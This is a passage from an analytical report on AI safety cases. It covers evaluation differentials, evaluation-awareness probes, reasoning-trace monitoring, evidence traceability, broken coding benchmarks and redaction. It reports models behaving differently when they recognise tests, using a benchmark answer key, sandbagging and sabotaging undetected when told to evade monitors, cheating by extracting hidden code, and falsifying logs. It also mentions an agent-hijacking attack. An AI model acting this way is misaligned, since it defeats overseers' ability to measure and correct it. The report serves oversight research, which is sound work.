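Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus the rate of the same behaviour, on the same tasks, in conditions like those of real use:

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in use.

Each kind of behaviour has its own differential, so a model might refuse harmful requests equally often in both conditions but cheat on programming tasks in only one. To compare behaviours, the researchers also divide each differential by how much the scores vary within each condition.

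In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, the rate in use would be 5% + 20% = 25%, and the claim would be false even though the model passed the test easily.

More tests would not reveal the error. The margin of error around the 5% result is about four percentage points either way after 100 trials, and less than half a point after 10,000. The extra trials make the developer more confident in the 5% figure, but they only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, and the rate in use is still 25%.

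Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example from outside AI. Their software detected official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the differential from a single averaged score. Suppose half the trials look like tests and half look like real use. One model misbehaves in all the test-like trials and none of the others, while another misbehaves in half of each kind. Both average 50%, but the first has a differential of 100 percentage points and the second has none. To tell them apart, an auditor must report results for the two conditions separately.

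The researchers then ask which claims still hold when a model is known to behave differently in tests than elsewhere. The claim that a model can do a task still holds, because the model did it. A claim about how often something happens becomes weaker. A claim that a rate stays below some limit may fail completely if models tend to hide the behaviour in tests. If nobody can create realistic conditions for comparison, the researchers would treat the claim as weakened until someone does.

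The paper contains no new experiments, and the −20 points in its worked example are invented. It applies its method to three published cases, but none supplies a full measurement. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was answering questions from a particular web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it. This shows that the benchmark score partly measured the wrong thing, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done if a real user had asked the same questions.

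Measuring a real differential is difficult because the auditor must construct conditions that the model treats as real use. If the model recognises those conditions as a test too, the two rates may match and the differential will look like zero. The conversations of Williams and colleagues come closest to solving this for chatbots. Nobody can do the same for a request to help release a pathogen, since a realistic version would need a realistic opportunity to release one. Vishwarupe and colleagues also worry that a developer that defines "real use" itself can pick the definition that makes its model look best.

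A clean test record is consistent with a model that behaves well everywhere, but also with one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The NRC's rule on alternative conceptual models at Yucca Mountain suits this problem well. A similar rule would require the developer to work through both explanations and show how much danger the second would involve.

### Evidence other than behaviour

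A developer might distinguish the two accounts through interpretability research, which studies the internal activity that produces a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on this activity in six models. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from deployment prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe scoring 0.7 would rate a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt 70% of the time.

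Anthropic has used a different technique, which looks for internal signs that a model recognises a test and can detect recognition the model never puts into words. According to a summary by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found these signs in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark, 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the research.

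But this does not establish what the model would have done otherwise. Anthropic did not measure the corresponding behaviour in realistic conditions, and a model might recognise a test without changing its answer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness may be several partly related phenomena, in which case a probe for one could miss another. For now, interpretability gives reviewers better grounds for doubting a clean test result than for trusting one.

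Reasoning traces are easier to use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of deception. A large part of OpenAI's safeguards depends on this. But the company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

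That is a serious problem for an inability argument, because a developer can no longer assume that a model's reasoning would reveal that it is holding back. However, OpenAI found the evasion mostly by telling Astra to evade, and in its other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

A drop in detected violations is harder to interpret when a model's written reasoning reveals less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the graders relied on written reasoning, as those of Williams and colleagues did, part of the apparent improvement could be due to graders missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. This effect may be modest. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their graders in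 a separate experiment with public chat data, the average forecast error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, and the difference was not statistically significant. But those were everyday conversations, and the reasoning might matter much more when models try to deceive their graders.

The trend may continue. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease". Fortune (2026) reported concern about OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra, which run data through the same layers repeatedly. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read their models' reasoning. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the reasoning trace.

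Training records are a third kind of evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could see when o3 began to reason about tests because they had access to versions saved during training. An outsider who tested only the released model would have seen the log-falsification result of 0.7% but not the earlier 95.2%. For this kind of reason, Apollo Research calls for third parties to assess training runs on its *Scheming research* page.

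Training records also help reviewers judge the other evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against its written reasoning, or against probes, may teach it to avoid detection. A clean reasoning trace is therefore stronger evidence if the developer can show that it did not train the model to produce clean traces. But reviewers cannot tell from training records what the model learned, because the same rewards can produce a model disposed to be honest or one disposed to do whatever passes the tests.

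### Combining the parts into one level of confidence

A developer that has assembled all this evidence still has to decide how confident to be in the whole case. Suppose the case needs ten claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If ten claims each have a 5% chance of being false and may not be independent, the developer can count on only a 50% chance that all ten are true. In the worst case, no two are ever false together, so the chances of error add up to 10 × 5%. If the claims are always either all true or all false, the chance that all ten are true is 95%.

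Dependence is a bigger problem when a developer offers several pieces of evidence for the same claim. Two tests that each miss one dangerous model in ten, for unrelated reasons, together miss one in a hundred. But if both miss the same models, because those models recognise when they are being tested, the second test adds nothing and the pair still misses one in ten.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this arithmetic to a small part of a published cyber safety case. The claim was that a developer would detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days: one to notice the attack, five to update the safety case and one to withdraw the model. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and judging safety arguments, which also requires supporting claims about the evidence and the reasoning,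 bringing the total to seven probabilities.

Multiplying the confidence levels for the seven claims, using illustrative values between 60% and 90%, gave an overall confidence of about 17%. Adding up the doubts gave a total above 100%, so that method guaranteed no minimum level of confidence. To reach 95% overall by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each claim. Nobody could honestly be that sure of detecting every new attack within a day, since some earlier attacks went unnoticed for weeks. A full safety case would contain many more claims.

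Barrett and colleagues found the exercise useful for deciding what to work on. In their example, answering the doubt about detection would raise the overall figure from 17% to 25%, while answering a doubt about whether managers would take the model offline would raise it to only 20%. Both figures use invented inputs, but the developer can see where more evidence would help most.

The total is much weaker as a measure of safety. Splitting one vague claim into five precise ones usually lowers the total, which penalises thoroughness. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust for this by hand, but that makes the result partly subjective. The inputs are also judgements. Barrett and colleagues propose obtaining them from a panel of language models acting as experts, so that others can repeat the process. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

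Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that have not been invented, so the cyber case relies on monitoring to catch them after release. If the monitoring is in doubt, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, which the developer cannot do well without knowing what the attacks would be.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), a later paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, who created the framework, presents a method that treats claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are. This should reduce the penalty for thoroughness, but somebody still has to judge how independent the claims are, which is the hardest judgement in the case when the evidence is the behaviour of a model that may recognise tests.

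According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend overall confidence figures mainly for less critical systems, and require the argument to be logically sound before anyone calculates one. A serious unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, however high the other numbers are. "The model may have recognised the test" is a defeater of this kind, so a developer would have to answer it before giving a confidence figure for the conclusion.

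If a case needs a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put it in the claim. A developer might claim that a chatbot gives a specified kind of harmful answer in fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary conversations, rather than claim to be 95% sure that it is safe. A reviewer could then ask for 300,000 trials with no such answer, the reasons for thinking those trials resemble ordinary conversations, and the figures from real traffic after release.

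## Can each claim be traced back to its evidence?

Suppose a developer gives a reviewer the results of 300,000 trials in which a chatbot never produced a harmful answer. The reviewer still has to find out which version of the model was tested, what instructions it had, and who decided which answers were harmless. The IAEA asked for results that reviewers can reproduce from the documents, but it was writing about waste repositories. Anyone applying its idea of traceability to AI first has to work out what the sources of a test result are.

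### A record for one test result

Vishwarupe and colleagues want auditors of AI tests to report the model's version, the date they used it, its sampling settings (which control how random its answers are), the tools and scaffold, the number of queries allowed, and any excluded cases. These details protect readers from a supplier that silently updates the model and from a tester who reports only the convenient runs.

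A safety case also needs to record how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities and who or what graded the answers. Differences in either can change the score even when the model stays the same. The IAEA would also have it record who made each decision and when.

In the following invented example, a company wants to release a model called Heron. Its safety case contains this chain:

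1. **Top-level claim:** Heron, as hosted in the company's chat product, gives novices no material help with growing a dangerous pathogen.
2. **Supporting claim:** Heron cannot reliably diagnose failed laboratory procedures, which anyone growing the pathogen would have to do.
3. **Measurable claim:** even after fine-tuning, Heron diagnoses fewer than 5% of the failures in a set of 80 problems.
4. **Result:** 12 correct diagnoses in 375 attempts, or 3.2%.

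The company ran the test on 8 March and kept this record of it:

| Item | Entry | Who decided, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint 41 (a saved copy from one point in training), fine-tuned on 600 human demonstrations | Training lead, 20 February |
| Limit for the claim | 5% | Biosecurity lead, 24 February |
| Attempts | 80 problems, five attempts each | Biosecurity lead, 24 February |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Version 12, full text stored | Test engineer, 1 March |
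| Scaffold and tools | Scaffold 2.4, with a calculator and no web access | Test engineer, 1 March |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 50,000 tokens per attempt | Test engineer, 1 March |
| Grader | Grading model 6 with prompt version 3; a biologist rechecked 60 answers | Biosecurity lead, 3 March |
| Elicitation | Two engineers tried nine prompts over three weeks and kept the best | Test engineer, 5 March |
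| Exclusions | 25 attempts in which the laboratory simulator crashed | Test engineer, 9 March |
| Transcripts | All 400, including the excluded attempts | Test engineer, 9 March |

A reviewer notices that the engineer chose the exclusions the day after the test, and opens the 25 excluded transcripts. In 14 of them, Heron had written the correct diagnosis before the simulator crashed. Including these brings the total to 26 correct diagnoses in 400 attempts, or 6.5%. The measurable claim is therefore false, and the two claims above it lose their support.

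The engineer may have acted honestly, since testers often discard crashed runs. But nobody could have found the problem from the published figure of 3.2%. The reviewer needed the list of exclusions, the date of the decision and the transcripts of the excluded attempts. If the company had deleted its crashed runs, the reviewer would have been unable to check any suspicion about them.

A reader might also use the same record to find a gap between the test and the product. Heron had no web access during the test. If customers can use it with a search tool, the result does not cover the product they will use.

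The link between a claim and its evidence can also be missing higher in the argument, before it reaches any test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. One supporting claim was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

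They also could not establish what the claim was about, because the published case did not specify whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards. Without that definition, a reviewer cannot tell whether a test result comes from the system the claim describes.

### One set of runs, three results

Some testing decisions that look like minor details matter more than anything else in the test. METR (2026) published a clear example on 26 June, after evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

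GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring such attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
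|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the scoring rule determines whether these tasks fall within it. Discarding attempts also loses data, and it left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

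The confidence intervals account for chance variation under one scoring rule, but not for the effect of changing the rule. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, and the highest estimate is nearly seven times that limit. A reader who knows only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would therefore badly underestimate the uncertainty.

Each scoring rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does its assigned task. But in a safety case about cyberattacks, a model that breaks into its own test has shown a relevant skill, and scoring the attempt simply as a failure would hide that. The record therefore needs to include both the scoring rule and the reason for choosing it.

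METR also believes that scaffold prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A record containing only "standard prompt" would be inadequate, because a later tester could not tell whether a lower cheating rate came from a better model or a reworded instruction.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The failure of the time-horizon estimate does not undermine this conclusion, which never depended on it. But METR did not name the other benchmarks, so if one of them later proved faulty, readers would not know whether the conclusion was affected.

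### When a test turns out to be broken

That possibility is realistic, because two of the best-known programming benchmarks failed in 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed the faulty ones. OpenAI linked the benchmark to its Preparedness Framework from the start, and acknowledged that preparedness work had to include examining the evaluations themselves.

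OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. If no model could honestly solve those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so their slow progress over the previous six months may have been partly due to the test.

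Other scores were too high because the models' training data contained the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that the parameter came from the software's release notes in its training data. A reader who saw only the score would have taken it as evidence of skill.

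OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the set.

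Some of those passes probably came from weak tests that accept incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' own change histories, and that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, but neither of its two announcements lists the safety conclusions that relied on the scores. Other organisations used the scores too. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, adopted the newer benchmark for its public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Each organisation that used the scores would have to search its own documents for claims to recheck.

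A register of claims would make that search quick. It lists every claim in a safety case with the evidence it relies on, so that anyone can start from a broken test and find the claims above it. After the February audit, an invented register might have looked like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Effect of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 104: The model cannot do the work of an experienced programmer | SWE-bench Verified score | Reopen, because the tests rejected some correct solutions and the model may be more capable |
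| 105: The new model writes better code than the old one | SWE-bench Verified scores for both | Reopen, because the new model may have seen more of the answers |
| 106: The model refuses to write malware | Separate test of refusals | No change |

Claims 104 and 105 fail for opposite reasons. A test that rejects correct solutions understates ability, which is dangerous when a safety case argues that a model is unable to do something. Memorised answers raise a model's score above its real ability, so a low score would still support the claim that it cannot do the work. Marking everything connected with SWE-bench as "unreliable" would hide this difference. The register has to record the content of each claim as well as the test it came from.

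Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a registry of this kind for system cards, the documents in which developers report test results at release. Each claim would get a unique identifier. Its entry would link the claim to the behaviour measured, the scoring method, the test conditions and the kinds of evidence available, and would record whether an audit had narrowed it. Later audits and model updates could then change a single claim without requiring a rewrite of the whole report. They also suggest that AI safety institutes in several countries could maintain a shared registry showing who had audited each claim and with what result.

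A registry entry would begin with a specification that quotes the original claim word for word and names the source of the evidence. A developer whose claim fails an audit might quietly replace it with a weaker one, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want the original and the narrowed claim printed side by side. If the registry is also indexed by source, a reader who learns that a test is broken can find the claims that relied on it.

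This is a proposal, set out in a few paragraphs. Its weakness is that a register contains only the dependencies somebody entered. If a manager approved a release partly because the coding scores looked reassuring, but the safety case cited something else, a search of the register would not show that the decision relied on those scores.

### What good records can and cannot fix

Random variation is the easiest obstacle to deal with. A groundwater model run twice on the same data should give the same answer, but a language model's output is usually partly random. Reviewers therefore have to reproduce a rate rather than an exact output. If a model succeeds in 3% of independent attempts, a set of 400 will usually contain between 5 and 19 successes. A second test with 18 successes is consistent with a first with 12, but one with 40 suggests that something has changed. Reviewers need the number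 of attempts and the sampling settings to make this comparison. The computer's setup matters too, because some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or the version of the programming language.

Records can also show when the released model differs from the tested one. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and what METR calls a "railfree" version. A result from one may not apply to the other, so the record has to identify which version was tested. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would show whether two checkpoints are identical, but it would not cover the system prompt, tools or safeguards. Even with these records, the developer would still have to repeat some tests on the complete product.

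Companies that use another firm's model have more difficulty tracing claims to evidence, because the supplier may update the model without announcing it, as Lee and colleagues warn. After such an update, a company's test results may come from an older version of the model, even though the name in its records is still correct. The company can record the date of each test and repeat a few tests regularly, but only the supplier knows what changed.

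Developers often reuse conclusions about an earlier model. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR started from its earlier finding that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, including AI systems that replicate themselves without permission. It then judged that the new model was a small improvement and that its architecture, training incentives and access to tools and resources had not changed in ways critical to risk. METR also measured the new model's time horizon, which was 2 hours 42 minutes.

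This is a reasonable way to reuse evidence, because METR identified the earlier report and the conditions under which its conclusion still applied. A long chain of such reports would have the self-citation problem that the IAEA warned about. The IAEA's remedy, citing the original source every time, would work just as well for AI. A developer could also list everything that has changed since the original test. Good records make the evidence possible to find, but somebody still has to judge whether the small changes add up to a large one.

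When the grader is a model, the developer has to record its version and instructions, just as it does for the model under test. Suppose a new model receives half as many bad marks as the old one, but the developer also replaced the grader in between. If the developer stored the old model's transcripts, it can run the new grader on them and find out how much of the improvement is real.

A grader can be wrong even when its work is recorded. The SWE-Bench Pro audit gives some idea of how far a careful automated review can differ from a human one. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and this process classed 200 as broken. Human engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks classed 249 as broken. The largest gap was in tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers identified as the main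 problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%. Such tests make models look more capable than they are, and a reviewer who relied on the agents would have missed many of them.

Claims about retired models are the hardest to check. After a company withdraws a model, outsiders can reread and regrade the stored transcripts but cannot run new tests on it. If somebody later suspects that the model recognised it was being tested, checking would require new trials under different conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that such trials are valid only for the version tested, so a newer model cannot stand in for the old one.

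The developer can avoid this by keeping the model's files and the software needed to run them. It has to store the files securely, particularly if the model is dangerous, and outside reviewers would depend on the company to run the model. Even then, a test that used the live internet cannot be repeated exactly, because the websites will have changed.

### Keeping the case up to date

A British nuclear safety case can go ten years between full reviews, but OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues needed three months for one round of review, with six people each working about a day a week. If they had started on GPT-5.6 Sol the day METR's report came out, they would not have finished before its successor arrived. The same six people could have done it in about three weeks working full time, but that estimate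 includes no time for the developer to answer and the reviewers to respond.

The comparison with ten years is a little unfair to the nuclear industry, which also updates its safety cases between reviews. ONR expects the dutyholder to manage every change, permanent or temporary, and to hand over responsibility formally when a case passes to a new owner. The IAEA expects an operator to examine any operational decision relevant to safety in an update to the case before carrying out the decision. This practice, usually called change control, is a better model for AI than the ten-year review because the case is updated whenever something changes rather than on a fixed schedule.

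The evidence records make change control possible. If a developer wants to edit the system prompt, it can list every result obtained with the old version and every claim that depends on those results, then repeat a sample of the tests and look for differences. Skipping this check is unsafe even for small edits, because the scaffold and standing instructions can greatly change how a model behaves, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in. Switching off a safeguard for one experiment would be a temporary change and need the same check.

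A safety case should also specify when it stops being valid. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found no such limit in Google DeepMind's case. They thought a limit was especially important there because the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation. Some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the company was working to create abilities that would invalidate its case. The reviewers wanted the company to describe what behaviour would show that the model had acquired them.

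In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, a more automatic approach. The developer attaches measurable indicators to claims, as the UL 4600 standard does for automated vehicles, and writes the argument in a form that software can check. For example, a developer might claim that fewer than one in 100,000 conversations contains a certain harmful answer, and grade a sample every week. If the rate goes over the limit, the software marks the claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, and alerts the person who must decide what to do.

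Lee and colleagues have since developed the idea into a design with three tools. A "builder" imports risk assessments and test results and updates the case after each round of testing. Government bodies or accredited reviewers use a "validator" to check that the case is complete and the evidence authentic. A "registry" stores the approved versions so that overseers can trace what changed between them. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government tender system, which is very different from a frontier model that changes every few weeks.

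Indicators work best for events that happen often. If the developer in the example grades 50,000 conversations a week, it should expect one harmful answer every two weeks at the permitted rate and one every week if the rate doubles. The developer would need about four months to tell these rates apart reliably, and it may have replaced the model by then. Automatic updates could also encourage people to stop reading the argument, and the Nimrod's safety case went unread even without them.

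An indicator can also improve for the wrong reason. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR could become more concerned, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. A dynamic safety case would record the same fall in detected misbehaviour as an improvement and leave every claim marked as supported. The developer could regularly stage misbehaviour that its monitors ought to catch, and reopen the claims whenever the monitors begin to miss it.

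## How open can an AI safety case be?

A record of testing a model on pathogens may include the laboratory advice the model gave, which no responsible company would publish. But if a company shows the record to nobody, everyone else has to trust its claim that the model is safe.

A transparent safety case has to be both available and understandable, and a case can easily be one without the other. Suppose a company publishes a 400-page case and mentions on page 312 that its testers had switched off the model's search tool. At two minutes a page, a reader will take more than ten hours to reach that detail, and may not realise that it undermines a claim on page 9.

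Conversely, a document can be clear but leave out much of the evidence for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) set out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have little to check those conclusions against.

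One way to test whether readers understand a safety case is to ask them which piece of evidence, if false, would overturn its conclusion. If they cannot answer, a longer document probably won't help them.

### One safety case, several readers

In nuclear regulation, the public and the inspectors see different versions of a safety case. A company that submits a reactor design to ONR for Generic Design Assessment publishes a version without the security-sensitive and commercially confidential parts, and invites comments from the public. ONR's inspectors see the full evidence and publish their own assessment reports, so the public can read independent specialists' views on the withheld calculations.

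This works only if the regulator gives its reasons as well as its verdict. In 2011, as the Yucca Mountain review was shutting down, NRC staff published a technical evaluation that gave their reasons but did not say whether the repository met the rules. An informed reader could still learn a good deal from it. METR's readers have the verdict but few of the reasons, which is less useful to anyone who wants to disagree.

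### The Licensing Support Network

The parties to the Yucca Mountain hearing needed more than summaries, because they had to argue about the application in front of judges. NRC required its own staff, the Department of Energy and the outside parties to share their documents in advance through an online database called the Licensing Support Network. According to GAO, outsiders had to show that they complied with the network's rules before they could join the hearing as parties. Two Native American groups did so and joined in August 2009, three months after the first ten participants.

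Each party had to deposit the documents it meant to rely on and any relevant ones that contradicted its position. If it withheld a document as privileged, commercially confidential or security-sensitive, it still had to deposit a catalogue entry, so opponents knew the document existed and could ask the judges to order its release. The Department had to certify that its collection was complete at least six months before it applied. A licensing board rejected the Department's first certification in 2004.

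The database grew to about 3.7 million documents. Spending a minute on each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. A collection like that is useful to lawyers and specialists who know what to search for, but most local residents would have learned more from a good summary.

AI developers could not safely put all their evidence in a public database, but they could publish a catalogue of it. Every withheld transcript or test result would have an entry giving its subject, the claim it bears on and the reason for withholding it. METR's report on Anthropic includes a similar table, which lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR warns, however, that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

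### Reasons for withholding evidence

Developers should not publish evidence that is dangerous in itself, such as a transcript in which a model gives a workable method for growing a pathogen. Regulators and outside reviewers with the right expertise still need to read the transcript, because a summary such as "the answer contained minor errors" does not show whether a novice could have corrected them. Regulators should have secure storage and staff with security clearance.

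Developers also keep test questions secret so that the answers do not end up in training data. This justifies withholding most of the questions from the public while the test is in use, but not the scores, the scoring rules or a few sample questions. The developer can publish the remaining questions when it retires the test. Reviewers and regulators should see all the questions, because some may be faulty, as the audits of programming benchmarks showed. They should also have some questions of their own that the developer has never seen, so that it cannot train a model to pass them.

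Security weaknesses are different because the reason to keep them secret often expires. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI published this account in September 2025, about two months after the joint work. The example also shows why reviewers need to see weaknesses that a developer considers harmless.

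Other weaknesses last longer. If a company's monitors reliably miss one kind of sabotage, the company may have no quick fix, and a published description could end up in the next model's training data. The company has good reason to keep that description from the public while the weakness remains. But a reviewer who does not know about the weakness cannot judge any claim that relies on the monitors.

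Giving reviewers secrets creates some risk, because attackers can target them too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information got out. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. A developer can reduce the risk further by having reviewers work on its own premises and equipment, but this also lets it watch what they do.

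Commercial secrecy is the weakest of these grounds for keeping evidence from a reviewer or regulator. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) routinely read trade secrets. A company that wants the NRC to keep a trade secret off the public record has to submit a sworn statement explaining the harm disclosure would cause, and the NRC can refuse. Anthropic faced no such check when it redacted METR's report.

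Anthropic also gave a safety reason for the redactions. METR had found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. He also acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

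McCandlish's argument is plausible, but the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed. The argument also covers only methods for making models more capable. It doesn't justify hiding a company's methods for monitoring its models, which competitors ought to copy if those methods work.

Nuclear security is the closest precedent. Inspectors need to know where a saboteur could do most damage to a reactor, but the public does not. In a US licensing hearing, even opponents of a plant can obtain protected security information if they need it for their argument and pass a background check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stages mock attacks on power stations and publishes the overall results without describing the weaknesses the attackers found. The IAEA says that security measures must not compromise safety.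 In these arrangements, the operator can ask for secrecy, but someone else can overrule the operator.

### What an outsider can check

If a developer publishes a redacted safety case and explains the redactions, readers can check whether the visible argument is coherent, but not whether the hidden evidence is sound. They also cannot judge how much the argument depends on that evidence unless the developer tells them.

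Someone who reviews the unredacted text can do both. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the original and assessed the scope of the redactions and the company's stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But such a reviewer still works mainly from what the developer chose to write down, and may never learn of a problem that the developer overlooked or left out.

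Government testers can find such problems by experimenting on the model or product, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. They may also have classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that the company lacks. But OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and the UK's AISI are voluntary, and successful tests of a finished product reveal little about what happened during its training.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so in principle they can compare a safety case with its underlying records and look for omissions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed such evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised them for OpenAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that leading AI companies pledged at the White House later that month to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". There were no common rules on what an evaluator must be able to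 see or publish.

### What happened to the September pledges

The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports.

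Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which adds the employee-level access.

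A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

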